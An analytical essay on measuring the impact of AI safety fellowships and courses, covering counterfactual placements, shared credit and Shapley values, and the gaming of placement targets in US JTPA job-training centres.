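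A MATS credential may only move a job from one candidate to another. Suppose MATS admits 100 people and puts 100 similar people on a waiting list, and that 60 in each group would get AI safety jobs if the programme didn't exist. Employers like to see MATS on a CV, so ten fellows get jobs that would otherwise have gone to ten people on the waiting list. Now 70 fellows and 50 waitlisted applicants have jobs. Comparing the two groups would suggest that MATS raised placement by 20 percentage points, but the total number of people with jobs is still 120, the same as without the programme.

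Each of those ten fellows could also truthfully say that they wouldn't have got the job without MATS. Better surveys and stricter interviews would not reveal the problem, because the people who lose out are outside the programme.

Kidd's account of hiring suggests the reality is better than this. He said AI safety organisations have money and want to grow, but can't find enough people who meet their standard. He mentioned one team at Anthropic that was tripling in size every year. If employers would otherwise leave positions empty, a fellowship that raises someone to that standard adds a person to the field.

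A credential can do the same if employers struggle to recognise good candidates. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that MATS tries to provide "credibility" through its selection process, a reference from a senior researcher and a finished piece of work. A mentor who has supervised someone for three months knows much more about them than an interviewer does. Even when a fellow displaces another candidate, the employer may end up with a better researcher.

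The credential argument is strongest for well-known jobs with hundreds of qualified applicants and weakest for specialised research roles that stay open for months. MATS could ask employers which kind of job each alumnus took and whether they had another candidate they would have been happy to hire.

### Organisations, papers and mentors' ratings

The organisations its alumni have started are MATS's best answer to doubts about its placement rate, because a founder doesn't take somebody else's job and may create several new ones. MATS reported in 2025 that 10% of its pre-2025 graduates had co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that were still active.

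The best-known example is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because the programme let the founders get to know one another and see each other's work before committing to anything.

Hobbhahn's career also shows what placement rates miss. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, he took a master's and a PhD in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. He was doing safety research on a grant before he joined MATS in 2023. MATS did not bring him into the field, so a careful evaluator would give it no credit for his placement. But if he is right about Apollo, helping him may be one of the most valuable things MATS has done.

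Other founders claimed less. In the 2024 survey, the founder of Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how AI models develop during training, told MATS that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. The founder of Cadenza Labs said it probably wouldn't have existed in any form without MATS. Someone who had organised two conferences said both that they probably wouldn't have happened without MATS and that MATS had made them happen sooner. The two answers may refer to different conferences, but they also show how hard such questions are to answer.

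The publication record is easier to check. By late 2026, MATS reported more than 220 publications with over 19,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 papers had at least 59 citations each. That is impressive for a programme less than five years old, and these figures come closer to measuring useful research than job titles do.

Citation counts don't show how much of the research was due to MATS. One of the papers MATS features, a well-known study of how language models tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, and MATS names one of them as its fellow. Without MATS, mentors at AI companies would have done some of this research with other collaborators. Fellows presumably sped up this work or let mentors take on more projects, but the count includes all of a paper's citations, however much the fellow contributed.

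Mentors' ratings could in principle give more information about quality. *MATS fellow selection* reports that mentors' average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in four successive cohorts, and that they rated roughly 25% to 35% of fellows as high quality. The scores for different abilities mostly rose and fell together, which suggests that mentors were recording a general impression. Mentors had also helped to choose the fellows they rated. Without a rating from before the programme, a high score is as likely to reflect good selection as good teaching.

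### Alumni who work on capabilities

Some critics worry that MATS trains people who then help to make AI more powerful. The 2024 survey suggested that this was rare, though the exact figure is uncertain. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4% after removing four of the five people it had counted. Two had not finished the programme in time to be part of the study, and two had answered after the data was collected. Including the two late respondents would give 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because it would still leave out other alumni who replied late.

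The label is also unclear. Of the three people from the relevant cohorts who chose it, one worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a large model, at Anthropic. Another combined pretraining with alignment, and the third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Alumni on the safety teams of frontier labs generally chose the alignment category.

More recent data suggests that a larger share of alumni work on capabilities. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni", says that eight work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 75% to 80% of alumni work in safety, about 10% work on capabilities. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 56 to one. People may have changed jobs since then, later cohorts may be different, or those working on capabilities may have been less inclined to answer a survey from an AI safety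 programme.

In 2023, MATS argued that a few such cases would be acceptable. It estimated that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation" and safety had more easy problems left to solve. The commenter now puts the number closer to 100, though they think ten is also reasonable. With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, MATS would do more good than harm even if a capabilities researcher did several times as much harm as a safety researcher did good.

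That calculation depends on what counts as safety work. Another commenter argued that making today's models more reliable could speed up AI development without solving the problems that more powerful systems will bring. A third wanted to judge programmes by whether they send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that test, an alumnus on a frontier lab's safety team might count against MATS. The grant-maker who wrote the post replied that so much money and talent now go into AI that field-building is unlikely to accelerate it much.

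MATS also said in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway. If so, counting alumni in capabilities jobs overstates the harm MATS causes, just as counting alumni in safety jobs overstates the good. Suppose 30% of fellows would have gone into capabilities without MATS and 10% do so after it. MATS would then have reduced the number of capabilities researchers, even if dozens of its alumni held those jobs.

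But this defence doesn't fit very well with MATS's other defence, that it selects people who already want to reduce the risks from AI. The more committed fellows were to safety before they arrived, the fewer MATS can have diverted from capabilities work.

It would help to know how many alumni work at each frontier lab and on which teams. A reader asked MATS what share of alumni work at labs in any role, and staff said they would publish employment data separately. The 2025 figure of more than 200 alumni at leading organisations combines Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the UK's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits, so readers can't tell from it how many work at the labs. A table of alumni by employer and type of work would let readers apply their own definition of safety work, and MATS could publish one without naming anybody.

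## Nine fellowships and the problem of shared credit

Somebody who attends two fellowships usually appears in the alumni figures of both. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* (2025) gives some idea of how common this is. Clay reviewed the profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships that could lead straight to a job. Six mainly do research: MATS, Pivotal, ERA, GovAI, IAPS and PIBBSS, which looks for people with PhDs. Talos, a policy programme, and Tarbell, a journalism programme, focus more on placing people in jobs. The ninth is Apart Labs.

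| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another after | Did another at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) | 45 (20.6%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) | 24 (20.3%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) | 17 (25.4%) |
| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) | 20 (32.3%) |
| Apart | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) | 11 (21.2%) |
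| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 | 1 (4.8%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 | 4 (33.3%) |
| **Total** | **647** | **80 (12.4%)** | **72 (11.1%)** | **139 (21.5%)** |

MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship beforehand as to do one afterwards. For ERA fellows it was the other way round, and Clay suggests that ERA is a feeder for other fellowships. That may be right, but with 84 ERA profiles, sampling error alone means the true share who go on to another fellowship could be from about 13% to 30%. Talos fellows were the most likely to have done another fellowship, apart from the very small IAPS group.

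Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows go on to another fellowship. One commenter compared them to students who do several internships before graduating, which seems fair. Another wondered how many come back mainly for the money, in which case a grant might suit them better than a second mentor.

The rows add up to 665, not 647, and Clay doesn't explain the difference. Some people who did two of the nine fellowships probably appear in two rows but only once in the total. But others seem to appear in only one row when they belong in two. For example, nine people moved directly between GovAI and IAPS, yet only four of the 12 people in the IAPS row had done any other fellowship. Even in a careful dataset, it's hard to decide which programme a person belongs to.

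Clay estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni, because many people don't mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. They include 218 people from MATS, which claimed 446 alumni at around the same time. People who left the field have less reason to mention a fellowship, and fellows are also more likely to leave out the less competitive programmes they did first, so 12.4% is probably too low.

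The same caution applies to Clay's finding that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, close to the rate MATS reports for itself. Clay had no formal definition of AI safety work and made quick judgements from data partly extracted with AI tools. If the profiles cover 40% of alumni, and half of the alumni without profiles work in the field, the true figure would be 62%. Clay also estimated informally that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

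### One career in four reports

Clay's 647 people took at least 799 fellowship places, counting one extra place for everyone who did an earlier fellowship and one for everyone who did a later one. If 80% of these people work in AI safety, and those who did several fellowships are no more likely to do so than the rest, then 518 people are in the field. Their fellowships can together report 639 placements, 23% more than the number of people.

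Courses and career advice add to this. The page for BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* course says its alumni have gone on to MATS, ERA, Pivotal and five other programmes. Adding up MATS cohort sizes would also count some people more than once, since about 10% of each cohort had done MATS before, according to a reply to Clay.

In this invented example, a software developer has a call with a careers adviser, who recommends a course. The course helps her get into a fellowship. She does a second fellowship to finish her research, and then a safety nonprofit hires her. The programmes' costs are also invented, and include what each spent on people who never found jobs.

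| Organisation | What it records | Cost per placement |
|---|---|---|
| Careers service | a plan change | $5,000 |
| Course provider | a graduate in an AI safety job | $5,000 |
| First fellowship | an alumna in an AI safety job | $40,000 |
| Second fellowship | an alumna in an AI safety job | $40,000 |
| Employer | a new researcher | |

Four programmes can each claim one woman's placement, and her employer also counts her as part of its growth. Anyone who added up the four programmes' reports would count her as four new people in the field.

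To a funder who thinks a placement is worth $60,000, each programme looks like a bargain, even though the four together spent $90,000 to produce one placement. Joey Savoie's *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018) gives a similar example in which four groups each spend $500 on a donor who gives $1,000. Each group reports a return of two to one, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

Savoie compares this to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, when separate groups of staff estimated deaths from different diseases in their own ways. In one country, their figures for the four leading causes of death added up to more than the total number of deaths. An outside project, the Global Burden of Disease Study, eventually solved the problem by counting each death once.

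Matching alumni lists across programmes would be fairly easy in AI safety because the field has a few thousand people. With their alumni's consent, programmes could give their lists to an outsider, who would match the names and publish only totals. A funder would then know how many different people the programmes had placed in total.

### When two programmes were both necessary

Matching names wouldn't settle how much of the developer's career to credit to each programme. Suppose she needed both the course and one of the fellowships, because the fellowship would have rejected her without the course and she wouldn't have got the job without the fellowship. She would not be in the field if either programme had been missing, so each has a counterfactual impact of one researcher. Adding the two impacts together gives two researchers, when only one person joined the field.

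If instead either the course or the fellowship would have been enough on its own, each programme's counterfactual impact is zero, because she would have got the job through the other. Yet she would not be in the field if neither had existed.

Halstead (2018), in *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, argues that such claims are fine individually but that it is a mistake to add them together. We find the course's impact by imagining a world without the course in which the fellowship still runs, and the impact of both by imagining a world with neither. These are different comparisons, so there's no reason to expect the separate impacts to add up to the combined impact.

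On ERA's *Alumni outcomes* page, for example, a 2025 fellow says that ERA had "a big counterfactual impact" on a paper called Deep Ignorance and on the plan for publicising it. That could be true, and other organisations that helped with the paper could truthfully say the same.

It may be fairly rare for two programmes both to be strictly necessary. An 80,000 Hours staff member told Savoie that the organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a plan change, and mostly treated itself as having sped the change up. If all four programmes claimed 30% of the developer's career, the total would be 120%, which is much better than 400%. But each programme would have to estimate its own share well, and Cotra's recheck a year later suggests that even 80,000 Hours struggled to.

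### Dividing the credit so that it adds up

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a rule for dividing credit so that the shares add up to the total. To calculate it:

1. List every order in which the contributors could have joined.
2. In each order, record how much the outcome improves when each contributor joins.
3. Average each contributor's improvements over all the orders.

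A course and a fellowship can be added in only two orders. If the developer needed both programmes, the one added second gets the credit, because nothing happens until then. If either was enough, the one added first gets it.

| | Both needed: course | Both needed: fellowship | Either enough: course | Either enough: fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course joins first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fellowship joins first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
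| **Shapley value** | **½** | **½** | **½** | **½** |
| *Counterfactual impact* | *1* | *1* | *0* | *0* |

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Say the developer has no chance of entering the field without help, a 10% chance with only the course, 60% with only the fellowship and 80% with both. The course's counterfactual impact is 20 percentage points (80 − 60) and the fellowship's is 70 (80 − 10), for a total of 90. The course's Shapley value is the average of 10 and 20, or 15, and the fellowship's is the average of 60 and 70, or 65, for a total of 80.

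Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, makes the main case for using this rule in effective altruism. It is the only rule that meets four conditions together: the shares add up to the total, contributors who make the same difference get the same share, someone who never makes a difference gets nothing, and a contributor's share of two separate projects combined is the sum of their shares in each. Pinsent (2023), in *Shapley values: an introductory example*, more cautiously says that no way of assigning credit is mathematically "correct", although this one has some sensible properties.

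Sempere also argues that Shapley values lead to better decisions. In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value, or each fund a separate project that produces 10. If they compare counterfactual impact, both prefer the joint project, because each can claim 15 units instead of 10, but together they produce 15 units instead of 20. Each donor's Shapley value in the joint project is only 7.5, so donors who compare Shapley values choose the separate projects.

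In another of Sempere's examples, a job produces 100 units of value, and several equally good applicants have nothing else to do. With three applicants, the organisation that created the job gets 75 units of credit and each applicant gets about 8. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant gets less than 2. (Sempere gives 85.7 for the organisation, which is the figure for six applicants.) If a field has plenty of qualified applicants and few jobs, a training programme would get little credit for adding another applicant, and most of the credit would go to people who create jobs.

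The rule also does better than dividing the total by the number of people involved, an approach the philosopher Derek Parfit criticised. Carter's *Dilemmas* retells a case in which four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place. Dividing the 100 lives by four credits you with 25 for staying, which suggests that you should stay, even though leaving would save 110 people in total.

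Sempere (2020) points out in *Shapley Values II* that your Shapley value is higher if you leave (28 lives) than if you stay (26 lives). A fellow who could either take a job that an equally good candidate also wants or start a project nobody else would is in much the same position.

### Problems with Shapley shares

Sempere admits that the rule has some awkward results. If two organisations are both necessary, each gets half the credit. If one of them then splits into two organisations, each of which is still necessary, all three get a third, so the two new organisations together get two thirds of the credit without doing any more than before. A fellowship could raise its share this way by turning its admissions team into a separate charity.

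Effort doesn't affect the shares of credit either. In one of Sempere's examples, Peter hears about a project and phones Anna, who puts in all the money and 100 hours of work. If the project needed them both, they get equal credit. By the same rule, an adviser who mentioned a fellowship during a one-hour call could get as much credit as the fellowship that paid for months of research.

The rule also requires more knowledge than programmes have. Dividing credit among the developer's four programmes would require knowing what would have happened under each of the 16 combinations of them, and MATS alumni already struggle to say what they would have done without one programme. Shapley values also don't remove the need to deal with selection effects, because if the developer would have entered the field with no help, the programmes have no credit to divide for getting her there.

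### What a funder needs to know

A funder deciding on one grant needs to know what that grant would change. A commenter on Savoie's post gives an example in which a charity evaluator spends $6 on research and another group spends $6 promoting it. Together they raise $10, and neither would raise anything alone. If the research will go ahead anyway, a donor who pays for the promotion turns $6 into $10. But the promoter's Shapley share is only $5, so a donor who relied on it would refuse to fund the promotion and miss a net gain of $4.

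The philosopher Toby Ord made the same objection to Sempere's example of the two donors. If the other donor has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project, your $1,000 would add 15 units there and 10 elsewhere, so you should complete the joint project. Ord suggested treating other people's past decisions as fixed and using Shapley values only for decisions that are still open.

Sempere replied that this rewards people for committing early. A donor who puts money into a favourite charity first can draw in other people's money that would have done more good elsewhere. The same could happen with fellowships. If one foundation pays for a fellowship's offices and mentors, paying for the stipends may be an excellent deal for another, even if the fellowship as a whole isn't.

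Halstead's strongest example against dividing the credit is a project that will produce $1 billion of benefits if you make the last contribution, which costs $2. If your share of the credit is a billionth, you would refuse, because you would be spending $2 for $1 of credit. That would be a terrible decision if everyone else had already paid. But if nobody had paid yet and each of a billion people had to spend $2, refusing would be right, because the project would cost $2 billion. So the disagreement is largely about whether other people have already made their decisions.

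A small donor who gives $40,000 to a fellowship probably won't change whether BlueDot runs its courses, so the marginal effect of the grant is the right thing to estimate. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has supported 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS, and its decisions about one can affect whether it should fund the others. It can therefore ask what the whole group costs and achieves, and which parts it could do without.

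In the developer's case, the four programmes spent $90,000 on a placement worth $60,000. If she needed the call, the course and the first fellowship but not the second, dropping the second would cut the cost to $50,000 and make the placement worth paying for. But Shapley shares would then give the three remaining programmes a third of the credit each, or $20,000, which is half of what the first fellowship cost. A funder who compared credit with cost would close that fellowship and lose the placement.

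Sempere's partial answer is to treat every dollar as a separate contributor. If all $50,000 was necessary, the fellowship would then get four fifths of the credit, or $48,000, and would be worth its cost. But someone would first have to work out which dollars were necessary, which is most of what the funder wanted to know.

### Programmes that feed other programmes

*EA risks falling into a "meta trap"* (Hurford, 2015) raises an older worry about long chains of organisations, in this case effective altruist groups that try to do good by recruiting or advising other people. One plan was to pay someone to find mentors for new student groups, which would recruit students, who would later donate to charity. Hurford had funded a version of this, but noted that it was five steps from helping anyone and could fail at every step. At worst, the movement could become like "Club Club", an imaginary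 student society whose only activity is recruiting more members.

Shah (2016), in *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, adds that each organisation in a chain can do well on its own measure while contributing little to the final goal. If a national team counts large student groups, the groups might invite big crowds to talks. If the groups count donation pledges, they might press students to sign pledges they later forget. Overestimates also multiply along the chain. If each of four organisations overestimates its effectiveness by 50%, the estimate for the whole chain is about five times too high.

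Chains may still be a good idea. Shah points out that an organisation near the top usually supports many others, so it's unlikely that all of them will fail. In *Why we need more meta*, Todd replied to Hurford that most people who run such organisations already know these arguments, and that the arguments don't show that the movement is doing too much of this work.

AI safety has similar chains today. BlueDot lists MATS, Talos, 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving among the places where its alumni work. An alumnus who manages research at MATS may be very useful, but only if the fellows go on to do useful research. Suppose BlueDot counts him as a success, MATS counts the fellows he helps, and some of those fellows later run courses. All of these counts can rise while the amount of research stays the same.

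Programmes could make this easier to see by reporting separately how many alumni do research or policy work, how many work in field-building, and how many have moved on to another training programme. In Clay's data, 17 of the 84 ERA fellows did another fellowship afterwards. If ERA had counted them as placed when they started it, about a fifth of its fellows would have been recorded as successes for entering further training.

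## Placement targets in US job training, and who is hard to place in AI safety

From 1982 until Congress replaced the scheme in 1998, the US government rewarded local job-training centres whose trainees found work. It also paid for a large randomised experiment at some of those centres, so economists could compare the placement figures with the training's effects, which nobody can yet do for an AI safety fellowship.

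The scheme, named after the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), had more than 600 centres. They offered classroom courses, subsidised work at private firms and help with finding a job to people on low incomes or welfare. The law told centres to serve people who "can benefit from, and are most in need of" training. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) point out in *The Performance of Performance Standards* that these two aims can conflict, because the neediest applicants aren't always the ones who benefit most.

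### The targets and the money

In 1987, every centre had seven targets. They included the share of adults who had a job on the day they left the programme, the average wage of those who did, and the cost per person employed. A centre that beat its targets got extra money for the following year. In *The JTPA Incentive System*, Courty and Marschke (2011) put the average award that year at 7% of a centre's training budget, and the highest at 57%.

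Centres could spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, but there is little evidence that many paid large bonuses. Managers had other reasons to want the money, since it paid for more training and local politicians liked to boast about the awards. Most targets weren't very demanding, because the Labor Department started from a level that three quarters of centres had reached in the previous two years.

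Because the targets were averages, a centre could maximise its score by enrolling only its most promising applicant. Some centres did seem reluctant to fill their places, and Mississippi paid part of its award money to centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets. Similarly, a fellowship can usually raise its placement rate by leaving its last ten places empty.

### Whether placements predicted long-term gains

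The experiment, the National JTPA Study, covered about 20,000 people at 16 centres in the late 1980s. Staff accepted applicants as usual, and then a random draw determined who could have the training and who had to go without it for 18 months. Researchers surveyed both groups after about 18 months, and some participants again after 30. The study took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate.

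Even an experiment like this can't show how much a particular person gained, because nobody is in both groups. Heckman and colleagues therefore sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. For each subgroup, they worked out the effect of training on later earnings and employment, and the results a centre would have reported, such as the share with a job on leaving. If placement figures were a good guide to the effect of training, the subgroups with the best figures should have gained the most.

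Better scores on short-run performance measures did not predict larger long-run gains from US job training. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) gives the full results for four performance measures and four outcomes, separately for men and women. In 20 of the 32 comparisons, including 15 of the 16 for women, subgroups with better performance figures had smaller gains.

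Most of these relationships were too weak to distinguish from chance. Seven of the 32 passed a loose statistical test that about three would pass by luck, and four of those seven were in the wrong direction. In the result most favorable to the targets, subgroups of men in which more were employed three months after training had larger earnings gains over 30 months, but this explained only 8% of the variation in those gains. The paper concludes that the short-term measures had "essentially a zero correlation" with long-term effects.

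One likely reason is that good training can lead to more training. A trainee who goes on to college earns little for a while and looks like a failure at the three-month check. Similarly, an AI safety fellow who starts a PhD may count for less than one who takes the first job on offer, depending on how the programme defines a placement.

Heckman and colleagues also found six similar studies of US training and welfare programmes, four of which reached much the same conclusion. In the Job Corps, a programme for disadvantaged young people, centres that ranked in the top third for three years running did not have systematically larger effects than centres in the bottom third.

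The study most favourable to placements as a measure looked at a programme that trained welfare recipients for one occupation, home health aide. Their jobs and earnings soon after the programme were a reasonable guide to how much they had gained from it. Placements may therefore be better evidence about a fellowship that prepares people with similar backgrounds for one kind of job than about a course that takes students, engineers and civil servants.

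These results don't prove that the targets were useless. The 16 centres had volunteered, and the 30-month earnings results rest on only 1,147 people. If the targets had made staff work harder and every trainee had gained an extra $100 as a result, comparing subgroups wouldn't have detected the gain.

### How much cream-skimming there was

A centre could also raise its placement rate by choosing people who were likely to find work anyway. In Tennessee, about 71% of adult trainees in 1987 found jobs. Heckman and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would have been 62% if a random selection of eligible people had enrolled. The nine-point gap includes the effects of both staff selection and people's own decisions about whether to apply, so it's hard to tell how often centres chose people this way.

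Another study followed the enrolment process step by step at four centres. Many people with little schooling had never heard of the programme, so cream-skimming doesn't explain why they didn't enrol. But even among people a centre had accepted, those who were black, poorer, out of work for longer or without a high school education were less likely to be enrolled, and this was the stage where staff had the most influence.

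Caseworkers at the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead preferred applicants with the lowest expected earnings, according to data on everyone who applied over two years. They apparently cared more about helping the neediest people than about the centre's score.

The Cook County centre in Illinois, by contrast, passed the pressure to meet targets on to outside providers. It paid them according to their results, set them much higher targets than the state had set for the centre, and chose them mainly on what their past placements had cost. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that such systems had led to cream-skimming without making training more effective. So cream-skimming did happen, but it depended on the centre and on how much its staff cared about the targets.

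Cream-skimming wastes money only if the people left out would have gained more than the people admitted. Assuming that training didn't change how the women in the experiment ranked by earnings, the lowest-earning fifth gained nothing over 18 months, nearly everyone above them gained about $800, and the top tenth gained more. Choosing between a woman in the middle and one near the top would therefore have made little difference, while reserving the places for the bottom fifth would have reduced the total gain.

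Some groups did gain more than others. Women on welfare, who tended to earn less, gained about $3,600 over 30 months, while other women seem to have lost about $900 from training. Among men, those who already had a job gained about $2,800 over 18 months, while those not looking for work lost about $2,200. Cream-skimming would therefore have been slightly harmful for women and slightly helpful for men. Most of the other differences were too uncertain to act on, and caseworkers probably couldn't have predicted them. Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream-skimming had only a modest effect on efficiency, and that people who object to it must do so on grounds of fairness.

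They also give an example of how a bigger loss could stay hidden. Suppose a centre gets equal numbers of four kinds of applicant and has room for half of them.

| Applicant | Gain from training | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the teacher, takes the first job offered | 100 | 50 |
| Suits the teacher, waits for a better job | 120 | 20 |
| Doesn't suit the teacher, takes the first job offered | 50 | 50 |
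| Doesn't suit the teacher, waits for a better job | 80 | 10 |

Without targets, the centre admits the applicants who suit the teacher, and the average gain is 110. With targets, it admits those who take the first job, and the average gain falls to 75. Every trainee now has the same measured performance, so a researcher who studied only trainees would find no connection between performance and gains, and might conclude that the targets had done no harm. At Corpus Christi, only about a third of applicants reached the random draw, so this kind of problem could easily have occurred there. MATS admits about one in twenty, and outsiders usually see only the people it admitted.

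### Choosing when to count

The clearest evidence that centres responded to the targets is when they recorded results. Before JTPA, centres could decide when somebody had officially left. According to *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003), some kept people enrolled for two or three years after last having contact with them, so an unemployed trainee never had to count as a failure. JTPA centres had to close a case after 90 days without training.

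Staff immediately recorded any trainee who had a job on her last day, and waited to record the others until they found one or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been about 20% lower if centres had recorded everybody on the last day of training.

Centres also chose when to record unemployed trainees based on how close they were to the target at the end of the year. Suppose the target is 64%, and 130 of the 200 people recorded so far have jobs, which is 65%. The centre has another ten people who have finished training and are still unemployed. Recording them now would cut the rate to 62% and lose the award, so the centre waits until next year. If 150 people had jobs, it could record all ten and still meet the target. If only 100 had jobs, it would already have lost the award, so recording them now would make no difference to this year's result.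 Courty and Marschke found that centres behaved roughly like this, delaying when they were just above the target and recording their unemployed trainees when they were far above or far below it.

Manipulating dates may have harmed the training as well as distorting the figures. The centres that did it most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) also concludes that the practice harmed the programme's real goal, and attributes the harm to staff spending time watching the caseload when they could have been training people. Badly run centres might also have been more inclined to manipulate dates, but either way a high score was a poor sign of good training.

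The Labor Department then moved the check to three months after people left, hoping to encourage training with lasting benefits. Courty and Marschke asked administrators how they responded, and nine of the 11 who answered this part of the survey said that staff had started tracking people until the three months were up. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the check. All of them said they stopped contacting people after the third month.

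BlueDot's claim about graduates who find roles within six months also depends on a fixed date. A fixed date is much better than letting a programme pick a different one for each person, but a programme could still offer short contracts that last just until that date. A funder could avoid this by not choosing or announcing the follow-up date in advance, or by checking twice.

A measure may track an organisation's real goal less closely once managers begin to reward it. Courty and Marschke tested this in *A General Test of Gaming* by comparing how closely a measure tracked the goal before and after rewards began. Their results were consistent with the link weakening, as Goodhart's law would predict. Koning and Heinrich (2013) note that paying welfare-to-work contractors by results has tended to raise measured performance but also to cause various distortions, and that some governments have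 gone back to fixed payments.

### Adjusting targets for the intake

The Labor Department knew that a centre in a depressed town shouldn't have the same target as one in a booming city. It used regression, a statistical method that estimates how each factor goes with the results, to set a different target for each centre:

*target = national starting point + the sum of (centre's value − national average) × weight*

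The weights came from two years of results across all centres. The table shows the calculation for a hypothetical centre in 1987, based on the example in *The JTPA Incentive System*.

| Factor | Centre | National average | Weight | Change in target (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| % women | 49.9 | 52.8 | −0.020 | +0.1 |
| % black | 41.2 | 23.8 | −0.081 | −1.4 |
| % Hispanic | 30.1 | 7.9 | −0.009 | −0.2 |
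| % on welfare | 35.0 | 29.8 | −0.276 | −1.4 |
| Unemployment rate | 8.8 | 8.0 | −0.623 | −0.5 |
| Population density | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.771 | −0.3 |

Two other factors, the shares of Asian and disabled trainees, hardly matter here. With a national starting point of 62.4%, the adjustments come to −3.8 points and the centre's target is 58.6%. (Courty and Marschke print −5.8 points and 56.6%, which doesn't match the factors they list.)

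The adjustment removes some of the reward for avoiding people on welfare. But a centre can still choose the most employable of them, because its target falls by the same amount whichever ones it takes. Something like this may have happened in Tennessee, where trainees on welfare were much less likely to have dropped out of high school than other eligible people on welfare. A centre could also look for applicants who lower its target by more than they lower its results.

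In 1988, nine of the 16 states in the study paid centres directly for enrolling people with worse prospects, such as high school dropouts or older workers. This is simpler than adjusting the target, but centres are paid for admitting people whether or not the training helps them.

Funders could adjust fellowship placement rates in the same way. As an example with invented figures, suppose that, across all fellowships, 85% of fellows who have already worked on AI safety find a job in the field, compared with 50% of those who haven't.

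| | Fellowship A | Fellowship B |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows with earlier AI safety experience | 80% | 20% |
| Expected placement rate | 78% | 57% |
| Actual placement rate | 80% | 65% |
| *Difference* | *+2 points* | *+8 points* |

B has the lower placement rate but does better than expected for its intake. But with only 50 fellows, chance could move B's rate by about 13 points in either direction, so a funder would need several cohorts to be confident that B was better.

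This adjustment doesn't measure counterfactual impact either, because it compares fellows with similar people at other fellowships rather than with similar people who attended none. Even if no fellowship made any difference, the calculation would still rank some above others. A funder using it would at least avoid penalising a programme just for taking newcomers, and programmes would only need to share a few facts about each fellow.

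### What carries over to AI safety

AI safety programmes have less reason to manipulate their placement figures than JTPA centres did. A funder may ask about placements, but it also reads alumni's research, talks to mentors and knows many of the staff, and no published formula ties payments to the number of placements. However, a small fellowship that depends on one large grant could feel more pressure than a centre that stood to gain 7%.

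Fellowships also select much more strictly than JTPA did, and none of the main ones has run a randomised trial. Without one, nobody can compare their placements with their real effects, as was done for JTPA. The near-zero relationship between the two in JTPA is therefore a reason to test AI safety placement rates, but it isn't evidence that they are worthless.

There is little direct evidence of cream-skimming in AI safety. Demonstrating it would require evidence that a fellowship changed whom it admitted because funders asked about placements, or that it turned down people it would have helped more than those it admitted. Neither seems to have been published. Mentors tend to choose MATS applicants with references from AI safety organisations, but they could simply be looking for good researchers.

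If cream-skimming does happen, it could do more harm than it did in JTPA. Someone who would have found work anyway could still earn a higher wage because of JTPA training. But when the aim is to get people into the field, a fellow who already has a 95% chance of getting there can gain at most five percentage points. Suppose the fellowship raises her chance to 98%, a second applicant's from 40% to 65%, and a third's from 5% to 10%. Accepting the first applicant would do most for the placement rate, but she gains only three points, while the second gains 25. Always taking the hardest case would also be a mistake, because the third applicant, who resembles the lowest-earning women in JTPA, gains only five.

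### Which jobs are hard to fill

Clay argued in 2025 that the field's training pipeline is built around researchers. The nine fellowships in Clay's own dataset fit this description, since the six that mainly do research account for about 80% of the profiles. Employers need other people as well. By spring 2026 the main shortages looked like this:

| Type of work | Who is scarce | What gets in the way |
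|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Senior researchers and research managers | Most fellows are at an early stage and need supervision themselves |
| Information security | Security specialists | Very few programmes train them for AI safety |
| Policy | People who know both the technology and government, and experienced political operators | Jobs can require a particular city, citizenship, degree or security clearance |
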